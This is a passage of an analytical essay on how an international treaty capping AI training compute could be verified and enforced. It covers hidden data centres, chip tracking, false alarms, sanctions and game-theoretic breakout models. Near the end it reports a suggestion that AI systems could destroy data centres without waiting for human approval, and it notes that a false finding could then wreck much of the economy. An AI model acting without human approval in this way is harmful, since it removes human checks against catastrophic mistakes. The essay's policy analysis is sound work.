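Even if compute could be measured perfectly, a rule would still have to define which computation counts as training. Developers increasingly have a model produce practice answers and then train it on them. Producing these answers takes the same kind of computation as serving customers. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to adjust a model and 4 × 10^23 to generate its practice answers. The developer exceeds MIRI's ceiling only if the second figure counts. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues think that distinguishing training from serving is too coarse a test for most of the rules they consider. Inspectors would also need to know where the training data came from, which companies may be more reluctant to disclose than the number of operations they ran.

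A developer could also split a run between sites. If ten data centres each had 10^23 FLOP that inspectors couldn't explain, together they could reach 10^24. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit, so that two small violations don't add up to a large one. To cover ten sites, the threshold would have to be a tenth of the limit, which is closer to the measurement error. A developer could create a similar problem by training one model in stages and declaring each stage as a separate run, so inspectors would have to trace which model each run started from.

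Further training an existing model takes even less computation. MIRI would cap it at 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could reach in seven hours. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, could reach it in about six months. Someone with a copy of a capable model could therefore exceed this cap without using a declared site.

As algorithms improve, training runs just under the compute ceiling can produce more capable models each year, defeating the ceiling's purpose even though inspectors would correctly report full compliance. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research would be even harder to check, because algorithms take up hardly any physical space and research on dangerous ones can look like ordinary computer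 science, so these restrictions would fall in the dead zone even if the ceiling did not.

### Punishing a breach that nobody can prove

Most alarms would probably be false, because most data centres would be obeying the rules. Suppose one site in 100 is breaking the limit, and a check catches 95% of violators but also flags 5% of innocent sites. For every 100 sites, it would flag about one violator and five innocent sites, so a flagged site would have only a 16% chance of being guilty. If a second independent check with the same error rates also flagged the site, that chance would rise to 78%, and a third would raise it to 99%. This is a good reason to use several methods, as long as they don't all rely on the same false declaration.

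False alarms are a bigger problem at large sites. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. This gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore most of them and look for alarms from many chips at once.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then request more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. Enforcing states could also impose a partial penalty, to deter a government from combining many ambiguous breaches into one serious violation.

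Partial penalties imposed on weak evidence can fail to deter cheating because they also fall on innocent governments. In the earlier example of a project worth 60 and a loss of 100 from sanctions, the government complies only if cheating makes sanctions more than 60 percentage points more likely. If weak evidence leads the coalition to punish cheats 70% of the time and innocent governments 20% of the time, the gap is only 50 points and the government cheats. Heavier sanctions could make up for the smaller gap, but they would also do more harm to innocent governments.

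Two governments might agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the rules count practice answers as training. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts to settle such questions, and negotiators could prevent many of these disputes by agreeing on counting rules beforehand. They would also need a rule for deciding whom to blame when a company rents chips in another country. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

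Penalties may also fail to separate forbidden uses from permitted ones. A run of 10^24 FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for three days, while a large country may use a hundred times as many chips for its banks, hospitals and factories. A chip embargo would eventually affect all of them. Baker and colleagues make the same complaint about American export controls, which restrict harmless uses along with military ones. At $30,000 a chip, refusing to sell 100,000 chips would also cost exporters in the country imposing the embargo $3 billion in revenue, giving them a good reason to lobby against it. Switching off existing chips would be quicker, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it could interrupt critical services.

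Good verification would allow narrower penalties. A coalition could keep selling chips to a violator's data centres if they accepted inspectors and limits on the speed of connections between groups of chips. The violator could then still run its existing models but would find it much harder to train a large new one. This would spare most ordinary users, although hospitals that use AI to read scans might need faster connections than the limits allow. If the violator refused to let inspectors in, the coalition would be left with the broad embargo.

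## Finding hidden data centres and proving a violation

Cameras, network limits and reruns of declared work are useless at a data centre that no government has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping anyone from training a forbidden model on monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding the chips already outside it. They think governments could manage the first two today, but expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a violation needs less hardware. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only once, for the hardware that existed when the agreement began.

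### What satellites can see

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs cooling equipment, which is the main feature that distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. The smaller the site, the more this equipment looks like that of an ordinary building.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
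| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Smaller data centres are harder to spot. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building would be unusual. A hundred H100s, however, fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, as do many shops and warehouses.

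They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If a government is trying to hide sites, they can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think those at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin because it comes from a single analysis, which used a 2025 program by Joshua Clymer to sort satellite images into data centres and other buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could be nearer 4,000 chips than 10,000. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller data centres than this program can.

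Finding a data centre somewhere in a large country is harder than recognising one in a picture. The research group Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, said that some are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it also warned that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult at 10 MW, a tenth of that size.

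### Chips that someone bought but nobody has found

Investigators can also start from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a proper search, and treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

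Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies from sales figures, company statements and analysts' estimates, so "traced" overstates how much is known about where the chips are. Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. The 20.2 million is also probably a measure of computing power in H100-equivalents rather than a count of physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so any such figure soon goes out of date.

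The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch thinks investigators may have detected from 10% to 80% of the diverted hardware.

Trade records can reveal small diversions. The American research organisation C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total. But a discrepancy in the records rarely proves a violation. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.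 The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the processors are, and under Epoch's model it is possible that none went to China.

Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites could train one model together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents today, thirty times as many as in a site that satellites would probably notice.

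### A shrinking target

A government that can find every 10 MW site is safe only while a dangerous training run needs a site that big. Better algorithms, better data, and chips that do more computation with the same electricity are all reducing the size required.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold improvement a year. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone has used to match an existing level of capability, which is arguably the most relevant measure for a violator who is copying others. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves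 by about 40% a year.

Suppose a forbidden project needs a 10 MW site today and its developers always have the latest chips. Multiplying the two rates gives the time until a smaller site could do the same work equally fast:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Time until 1 MW is enough | Time until 0.1 MW is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 27 months | 54 months |
| 3-fold | 19 months | 39 months |
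| 10-fold | 10 months | 21 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 12 months |

A chip embargo would slow this down. With no new hardware and a threefold gain from algorithms, the first step would take 25 months instead of 19. MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research would slow it much more if they worked. Barnett (2026) expects in *The Closing Window* that, without such restrictions, compute limits will eventually become unenforceable, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

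The estimates deserve some suspicion because, as Ho says, the evidence is shoddy. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and researchers have to assume that all of them have equally good software. Some gains also depend on scale, so a hidden developer with little hardware would miss part of them. In one experiment that Ho cites, a newer model design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale and 26 times as efficient when both used thirty times more computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports more worrying results for enforcement. Over its sample period, improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, but the computation needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. If a modest capability is dangerous, such a fall would very quickly make hidden data centres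 harder to find.

### From a flagged building to a finding of guilt

False alarms are already a problem at declared sites, and they are worse in a search of a whole country, where almost no buildings hide a violation. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate buildings hides a forbidden project, and a test flags 90% of buildings that hide one and 5% of those that don't. The 90% figure is about the detection rate that nuclear safeguards aim for, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The test will probably flag the right building, but it will also flag about 50 others, so the chance that a flagged building hides the project is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95), or 1.8%.

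A building that houses a violation is 18 times as likely to test positive as one that does not. Each further positive result from an independent test with the same error rates therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by 18.

| Positive tests | Expected guilty buildings | Expected innocent buildings | Chance that a flagged building is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.5 | about 25% |
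| 3 | 0.73 | 0.12 | about 85% |

Requiring three positive tests would miss 27% of violators. The tests also have to be independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, but their lists of lookalikes for both include hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. If half of the innocent buildings flagged by the first test are also flagged by the second, a building flagged by both has only a 3% chance of being guilty.

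How sure a coalition needs to be before it acts depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose that letting a violator continue would do 60 units of harm, and that any response would stop it. A pointless inspection does 1 unit of harm, sanctions on an innocent country do 60, and an airstrike on an innocent country does 600. A response is justified if the chance of guilt exceeds the harm it would do if mistaken, divided by that harm plus 60. An inspection is therefore justified above a 1.6% chance of guilt, sanctions above 50% and an airstrike above 91%. One positive would be enough for an inspection and three for sanctions, but three would not be enough for an airstrike.

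People who expect a forbidden model to cause a global catastrophe would put the harm of missing a violator far above 60. If that harm is set at 6,000, an airstrike is justified once the chance of guilt passes 9%. Two positive tests would then be enough, even though the target would have a 75% chance of being innocent. Two governments that agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to attack, because they put different values on the harm of missing a violator.

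A coalition would also have to ration inspections in the first steps of a ladder, because the first test in this example flags about 51 buildings and the MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 per country per year. The coalition could send written questions about all of the flagged buildings, run a second test remotely, and inspect only the three or so that both tests flag.

### When a government refuses inspectors

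An inspection gives much stronger evidence than another remote test, because people inside a building can see whether it is full of AI chips. Baker and colleagues think satellite images and public information are especially useful when combined with visits to suspect sites. Under the MIRI draft, a secret room with 1,000 idle chips would already be a breach, so the inspectors wouldn't have to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

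An accused government may refuse to let inspectors in even if it is innocent. Barnett points out that some AI chips may be in sensitive military data centres. If 90% of guilty governments and 20% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal after two positive tests raises the chance of guilt from about 25% to 59%. A refusal is therefore suspicious, but still weak grounds for a severe penalty.

A treaty can make violations easier to prove by making it a punishable breach to refuse an inspection, whatever the building contains. Proving a refusal doesn't require secret intelligence. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision it suspended in June. In April the IAEA's board found North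 Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, although the agency had not proved what was at the sites.

The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be nearly as heavy as the penalty for the violation, or a guilty government will refuse and accept the lighter penalty. But this forces an innocent government with military secrets to either expose them or be punished. One compromise is the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that the host may cover sensitive equipment as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

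### Who decides, and on whose evidence

Existing treaties offer alternatives to the MIRI Council, where the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Under nuclear safeguards, IAEA inspectors report the facts, a board of 35 governments votes on whether a state is in breach, and the Security Council decides on penalties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state cannot block it alone. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser looks foolish or malicious if the inspectors find nothing.

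Much of the best evidence would come from spies, intercepted messages and military satellites. If the accuser shows it, the accused may work out where it came from and cut off the source. One answer is to use secret intelligence only to tell inspectors where to look, and to base the case on what they find. Another is to confirm the intelligence with evidence that is easier to share, such as commercial satellite images or electricity data, which Scher and colleagues consider less sensitive than most intelligence. Sometimes a government will decide that the case justifies the risk of revealing some intelligence. In 1993 American officials showed the IAEA board satellite photographs of the suspected North Korean sites at a closed meeting.

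Other governments' intelligence agencies can also vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence, but their agreement means little if they all rely on the same source.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned in November and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding the stockpiles the agencies had described. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. An American-led coalition invaded 13 days later. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles either, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their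 pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had invented the story. German intelligence questioned him and passed on about a hundred reports, which analysts counted as separate pieces of evidence even though they all came from him.

Analysts also took the lack of discoveries as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. They had some reason to, since inspectors had missed a large secret nuclear programme there before 1991. But inspections are pointless if every possible result counts as evidence of guilt. Saddam Hussein had added to the suspicion by obstructing inspectors for years. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran. A government with nothing to hide may refuse an inspection for similar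 reasons.

The MIRI draft would allow a similar mistake, because a member may attack on "credible evidence" before the Council has reviewed it. The American government would have said in March 2003 that its evidence was credible. Negotiators could require the accuser to wait for an inspectors' report, but a real violator would keep training in the meantime.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

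Even honest and careful governments may have to punish on evidence that they know could be wrong. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), a model of firms that agree to keep output low and prices high. The firms can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak. To deter cheating, the firms return to full competition for a fixed period whenever the price drops below a certain level. No firm then has a reason to cheat, and every firm knows this, but weak demand still triggers these periods of competition. If the firms ignored those price drops, cheating would become profitable.

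States that share a compute limit would face the same problem whenever their monitoring is unreliable. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 10 to a government, and a secret violation would gain it an extra 8. A violation sets off an alarm half the time. After an alarm, cooperation stops for a fixed number of years, which are worth nothing to anyone.

| Chance of a false alarm each year | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Share of years lost although nobody cheats |
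|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 9% |
| 20% | 6 years | 55% |
| 30% | No length is enough | – |

With a 5% false alarm rate, cheating raises the chance of a two-year suspension by 45 percentage points. The average year is worth 9.1 to a government after allowing for future false alarms, so it loses 18.2 from a suspension. The expected loss from cheating is 45% of that, or 8.2, which is slightly more than the gain. With a 30% rate, false alarms would soon end the cooperation anyway. A government would lose only 33 if cooperation ended forever, and cheating makes that just 20 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss is 6.7, which is less than the gain. Even with a 5% rate, no suspension could deter a violation worth more than 90, and some governments may value a superintelligent system at far more than that.

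States have an advantage over the firms in Green and Porter's model because they can investigate an alarm before they respond to it. An inspection that clears an innocent government prevents years of lost cooperation, so a coalition may get more deterrence from spending money on inspectors than from imposing heavier penalties. But the firms all see the same price, so they agree on when a punishment starts and ends, whereas governments would each have their own secret intelligence. If one government saw an alarm that the others could not, they might mistake its response for the first violation.

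## Whether penalties can act before the violator gains

A coalition that has proved a violation still has to respond before the violator gets what it wanted. The targets in Pape's successful or unclear cases took 14 months on average to give in. In that time, about 70 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, 700 could reach 10^25 and 70,000 could reach 10^27. A violator with more chips than its run required in that time would finish first, so sanctions that worked at the average speed could interrupt a run only if the violator had few chips or the ceiling was very high.

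Waiting longer for sanctions to work doesn't help much, since most successes come in the first two years. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, explain that targets adjust, so a target loses most at the start and its long-term gain from complying shrinks over time. In their model of an oil boycott of Iran, the political effect was significant only in the first two years and reversed after six or seven. The Security Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea over eleven years, which gave the country time to adjust.

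A coalition has more time if it responds to preparations for a training run. A government may have to move chips out of monitored sites, turn inspectors away or build a secret data centre months before training starts. But Finke estimates that a frontier data centre can be built in about four months at the fastest, still much less than 14 months.

### A gain that is hard to take back

A trained model is a file that its owner can copy any number of times, unlike Iran's uranium, which inspectors could weigh. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. The engineers would also remember which methods had worked, so repeating the run would be easier than the first attempt. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a violator that keeps copying its model and research out of the data centre during the project. Other states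 could then destroy the data centre, and the violator would still have a head start.

Some proposals would make models harder to copy. Astral Codex Ten describes monitored data centres whose outside connections are so slow that sending a model over the network would take decades, and whose guards search people for drives. Other states could then seize or destroy every copy, but only at sites they knew about.

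A penalty imposed after training can still limit what a violator does with its model. Running a model across an army or an economy takes many chips, and training its successor takes many more. A chip embargo would therefore reduce the value of the finished model, especially if its training only slightly exceeded the compute ceiling and the violator needed a larger model to gain anything important.

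Late penalties can also deter other governments, but they deter least when a government expects its model to make it immune to punishment. Suppose sanctions would do a government 100 units of harm, but it could ignore them if its AI project succeeded. If it thinks the project has a 70% chance of success, it expects only 30 units of harm from sanctions.

### Plan A and the race between two clocks

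In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario that its *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies publish their research methods. Chip production continues because the AI Futures Project thinks extra computing power is easier to monitor than better algorithms and lets developers choose safer, less efficient designs.

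Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model to test whether an agreement like this could last. It has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. Either country may attempt a breakout, a secret resumption of development meant to win an advantage before the other can respond. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development too, and the two race. The model includes no other response, such as sanctions.

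The response window is the time available to detect a breakout and respond to it. Gan sets it at 12 months at the start of the pause, twice the follower's original lag. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer to the paused leader.

### What each country gains

Each country in Gan's example values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both develop more capable AI. A catastrophe would wipe out all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one develops more capable AI and 40% if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

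| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other keeps waiting | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries do better by cooperating than by racing, but a country that breaks out successfully does better still. The threat to resume development is credible because the victim of a breakout gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

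A country that breaks out gains 0.7 over cooperation if the other doesn't find out in time, and loses 1.5 if it does. It is therefore better off complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. Suppose monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that no finding arrives within a window of w months is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this chance to be no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, so the monitoring rate has to satisfy

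m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w.

With a 12-month window, that is 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. This rate is enough to make a breakout unattractive, but a government that attempted one anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. A coalition that considered even one breakout catastrophic would want much more monitoring.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In the example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89, months, which Gan calls the critical window.

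### Why the agreement runs out of time

The follower stays equally far behind during the pause, but each month it has more chips, so it could catch up faster. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
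| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports any particular value for survival or strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also an assumption. Halving that cost keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, cooperation extends to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

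The result also depends on how similar the countries are. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Six months would also be too short in Gan's example.

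Plan A's five-year pause may be easier to enforce than the 18.9 months suggest. Forethought quotes a supplement to the plan in which the world's computing power grows 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040, compared with fourfold a year in Gan's example. At the middle of the Plan A range, growth that takes 18.9 months in Gan's example would take about 57 months. The response window would therefore shrink much more slowly. However, companies would also publish algorithms that were too dangerous to use during the pause, and a violator could adopt them all at once.

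The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Gan's follower needs only months, even though its own research is equivalent to about 1.7% of the leader's computing power, because it copies most of its progress from the leader and only has to catch up with a rival that has stopped. The secret project has to go well beyond the existing frontier.

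### Adding sanctions to the model

The calculation in this part is an extension of Gan's model and does not appear in the paper. Suppose that a violator caught in time suffers a penalty s in addition to the return to racing. Its payoff falls from 1.0 to 1.0 − s. Compliance is then the better choice if

m ≥ ln((2.2 + s) ÷ (1.5 + s)) ÷ w.

A penalty of 1 would cancel everything the violator gets from the race and lower the 0.383 to 0.247. The most that either country will pay for monitoring does not change, because the penalty applies only to a country that joins the agreement and cheats. The critical window therefore falls from 6.89 months to 0.247 ÷ 0.0556, or 4.44 months, and cooperation can last until about month 30.6 instead of month 18.9.

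This result assumes the other country resumes development at once. If it tries sanctions first, each month it waits uses up a month of the response window. The table compares four responses, assuming a ladder's steps add up to the same total penalty of 1.

| Response to a finding | Delay before resuming, in months | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
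| Resume at once, no sanctions | 0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Resume at once and impose sanctions | 0 | 4.44 | about 30.6 |
| Three one-month steps of sanctions, then resume | 3 | 7.44 | between 16 and 17 |
| Three three-month steps of sanctions, then resume | 9 | 13.44 | never |

Graduated sanctions with three one-month steps are worse than having no sanctions and resuming at once. If each step lasts three months, no agreement is possible even on the first day, when the follower needs only 12 months to catch up.

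The penalty of 1 shortens the critical window by 2.45 months, so it can offset a delay of at most that length. A heavier penalty could offset a longer delay. With a nine-month delay, the penalty would have to be about 2.4, almost the entire value of cooperation, for the agreement to work even on the first day. No penalty could offset a 12-month delay.

In this model, sanctions therefore help when they are imposed alongside the main response, but hurt when the harm from delaying that response outweighs the benefit of threatening sanctions. The same would be true if the main response were sabotage, as long as the sabotage restored the other side's position. The MIRI draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, which would make cooperation end less than a month sooner. The draft's preference for trying economic measures before force could lose far more time, because the draft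 sets no deadline for those measures.

The extension leaves out penalties on violators caught too late for the main response to work. Suppose instead that sanctions are the only response and can come at any time. A successful breakout gains 0.7 over cooperation, so a penalty of 1 deters it if the chance of ever being caught is at least 70%. At the highest monitoring rate either country will pay for, the chance of being caught takes about 22 months to reach 70%. Late sanctions could therefore deter a breakout, but only if the violator expected to suffer them even nearly two years later, when it might be far ahead.

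### Penalties that are uncertain or expensive

Real penalties are less certain than the one in the extension. If a violator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other side will impose a penalty of 1, the penalty counts as 0.5. The critical window is then 5.40 months instead of 4.44, and the penalty makes up for only a month and a half of delay.

Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. In a single-round model, a government that has already resumed development gains nothing by also imposing sanctions, so the violator has no reason to expect them. The government needs some other reason to follow through, such as deterring the next violator or a treaty rule that makes the penalties automatic.

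However, the sanctions in this model only have to do damage that the violator expects; they don't have to force a concession. The roughly 10% chance of a concession from a determined government is therefore too pessimistic a guide to how well sanctions could support another response.

### Is a temporary lead decisive?

Gan assumes that a follower gains the strategic advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. This is a strong assumption, and the model gives some reason to doubt it. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before resuming, the leader would still be first to build an AI better than top human experts, at month 39.6. Once the follower was ahead, it would have nobody to copy, and its research would run at only 13% of the leader's speed.

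A breakout is therefore decisive in this example only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's data centres. If it can't, the leader has much more time to respond, and relying on slower penalties is less dangerous.

Between equally capable countries, any secret progress immediately puts the violator ahead, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how large a lead the violator needs. Gan finds that if a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the assumed monitoring cost. If the violator needs 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. In the main example, the leader could also cheat, but its window is fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as the leader gains chips, cooperation ends at month 12.4 there too.

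### Findings that may be false

Every finding in the model is true and public, so both countries know when to resume development. Suppose monitoring also produced one false finding every 100 months on average. A 36-month pause would then have a 30% chance of at least one false finding. If each false finding started a race, the value of cooperation before monitoring costs would fall from 2.5 to about 2.05. A penalty of 1 on the wrongly accused country would reduce the value for that country by another 0.3.

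A delay would give inspectors time to check a finding, which is the best argument for a mild first step. But the coalition could use the same time to get ready to resume, for example by reserving chips and assembling its researchers. It would then lose less of the response window if the finding proved true.

### When the response causes the harm

Resuming development punishes a violator by restarting the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. The 40% chance of catastrophe in Gan's payoffs represents how governments might see the danger. In the underlying simulation, the chance is much higher, at 80%, if both countries race from the start, and 2.3% if both complete the 36-month pause.

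At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to resume becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4, so cooperation can hold for only about four months. A coalition that fears superintelligence as much as MIRI does would find it even harder to convince anyone that it would resume.

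The extra chips built during the pause make the problem worse. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 under Plan A, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks if it began in 2033 and perhaps a day if it began in 2040. Sanctions could do nothing in that time, and even a finding of a violation within a few days might come too late.

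Plan A therefore relies instead on both sides losing their new chips if the deal collapses. It would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither country could easily defend its own. After a collapse, both sides would fall back on smaller reserves that matched the balance of power before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, expresses the hope that the owners would destroy their own equipment as they left, so that nobody would have to bomb it.

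Forethought doubts that governments would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and destroying both countries' main data centres, chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Destruction would also leave China further behind. In 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States under the plan, but only a tenth as much in the reserves. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false finding of cheating could then lead to the destruction of much of the world economy before anyone had checked the finding.

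Secret cheating may not be the most likely way for a deal to limit training compute to fail. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake it or come close enough to force it to end. Penalties for cheating would do little to stop a new president from openly abandoning the deal.

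Forethought leans towards freezing chip production first and letting algorithms improve slowly. In Gan's model, only growth in computing power shrinks the response window, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. But new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and developers might have to use designs whose reasoning is harder for people to read.
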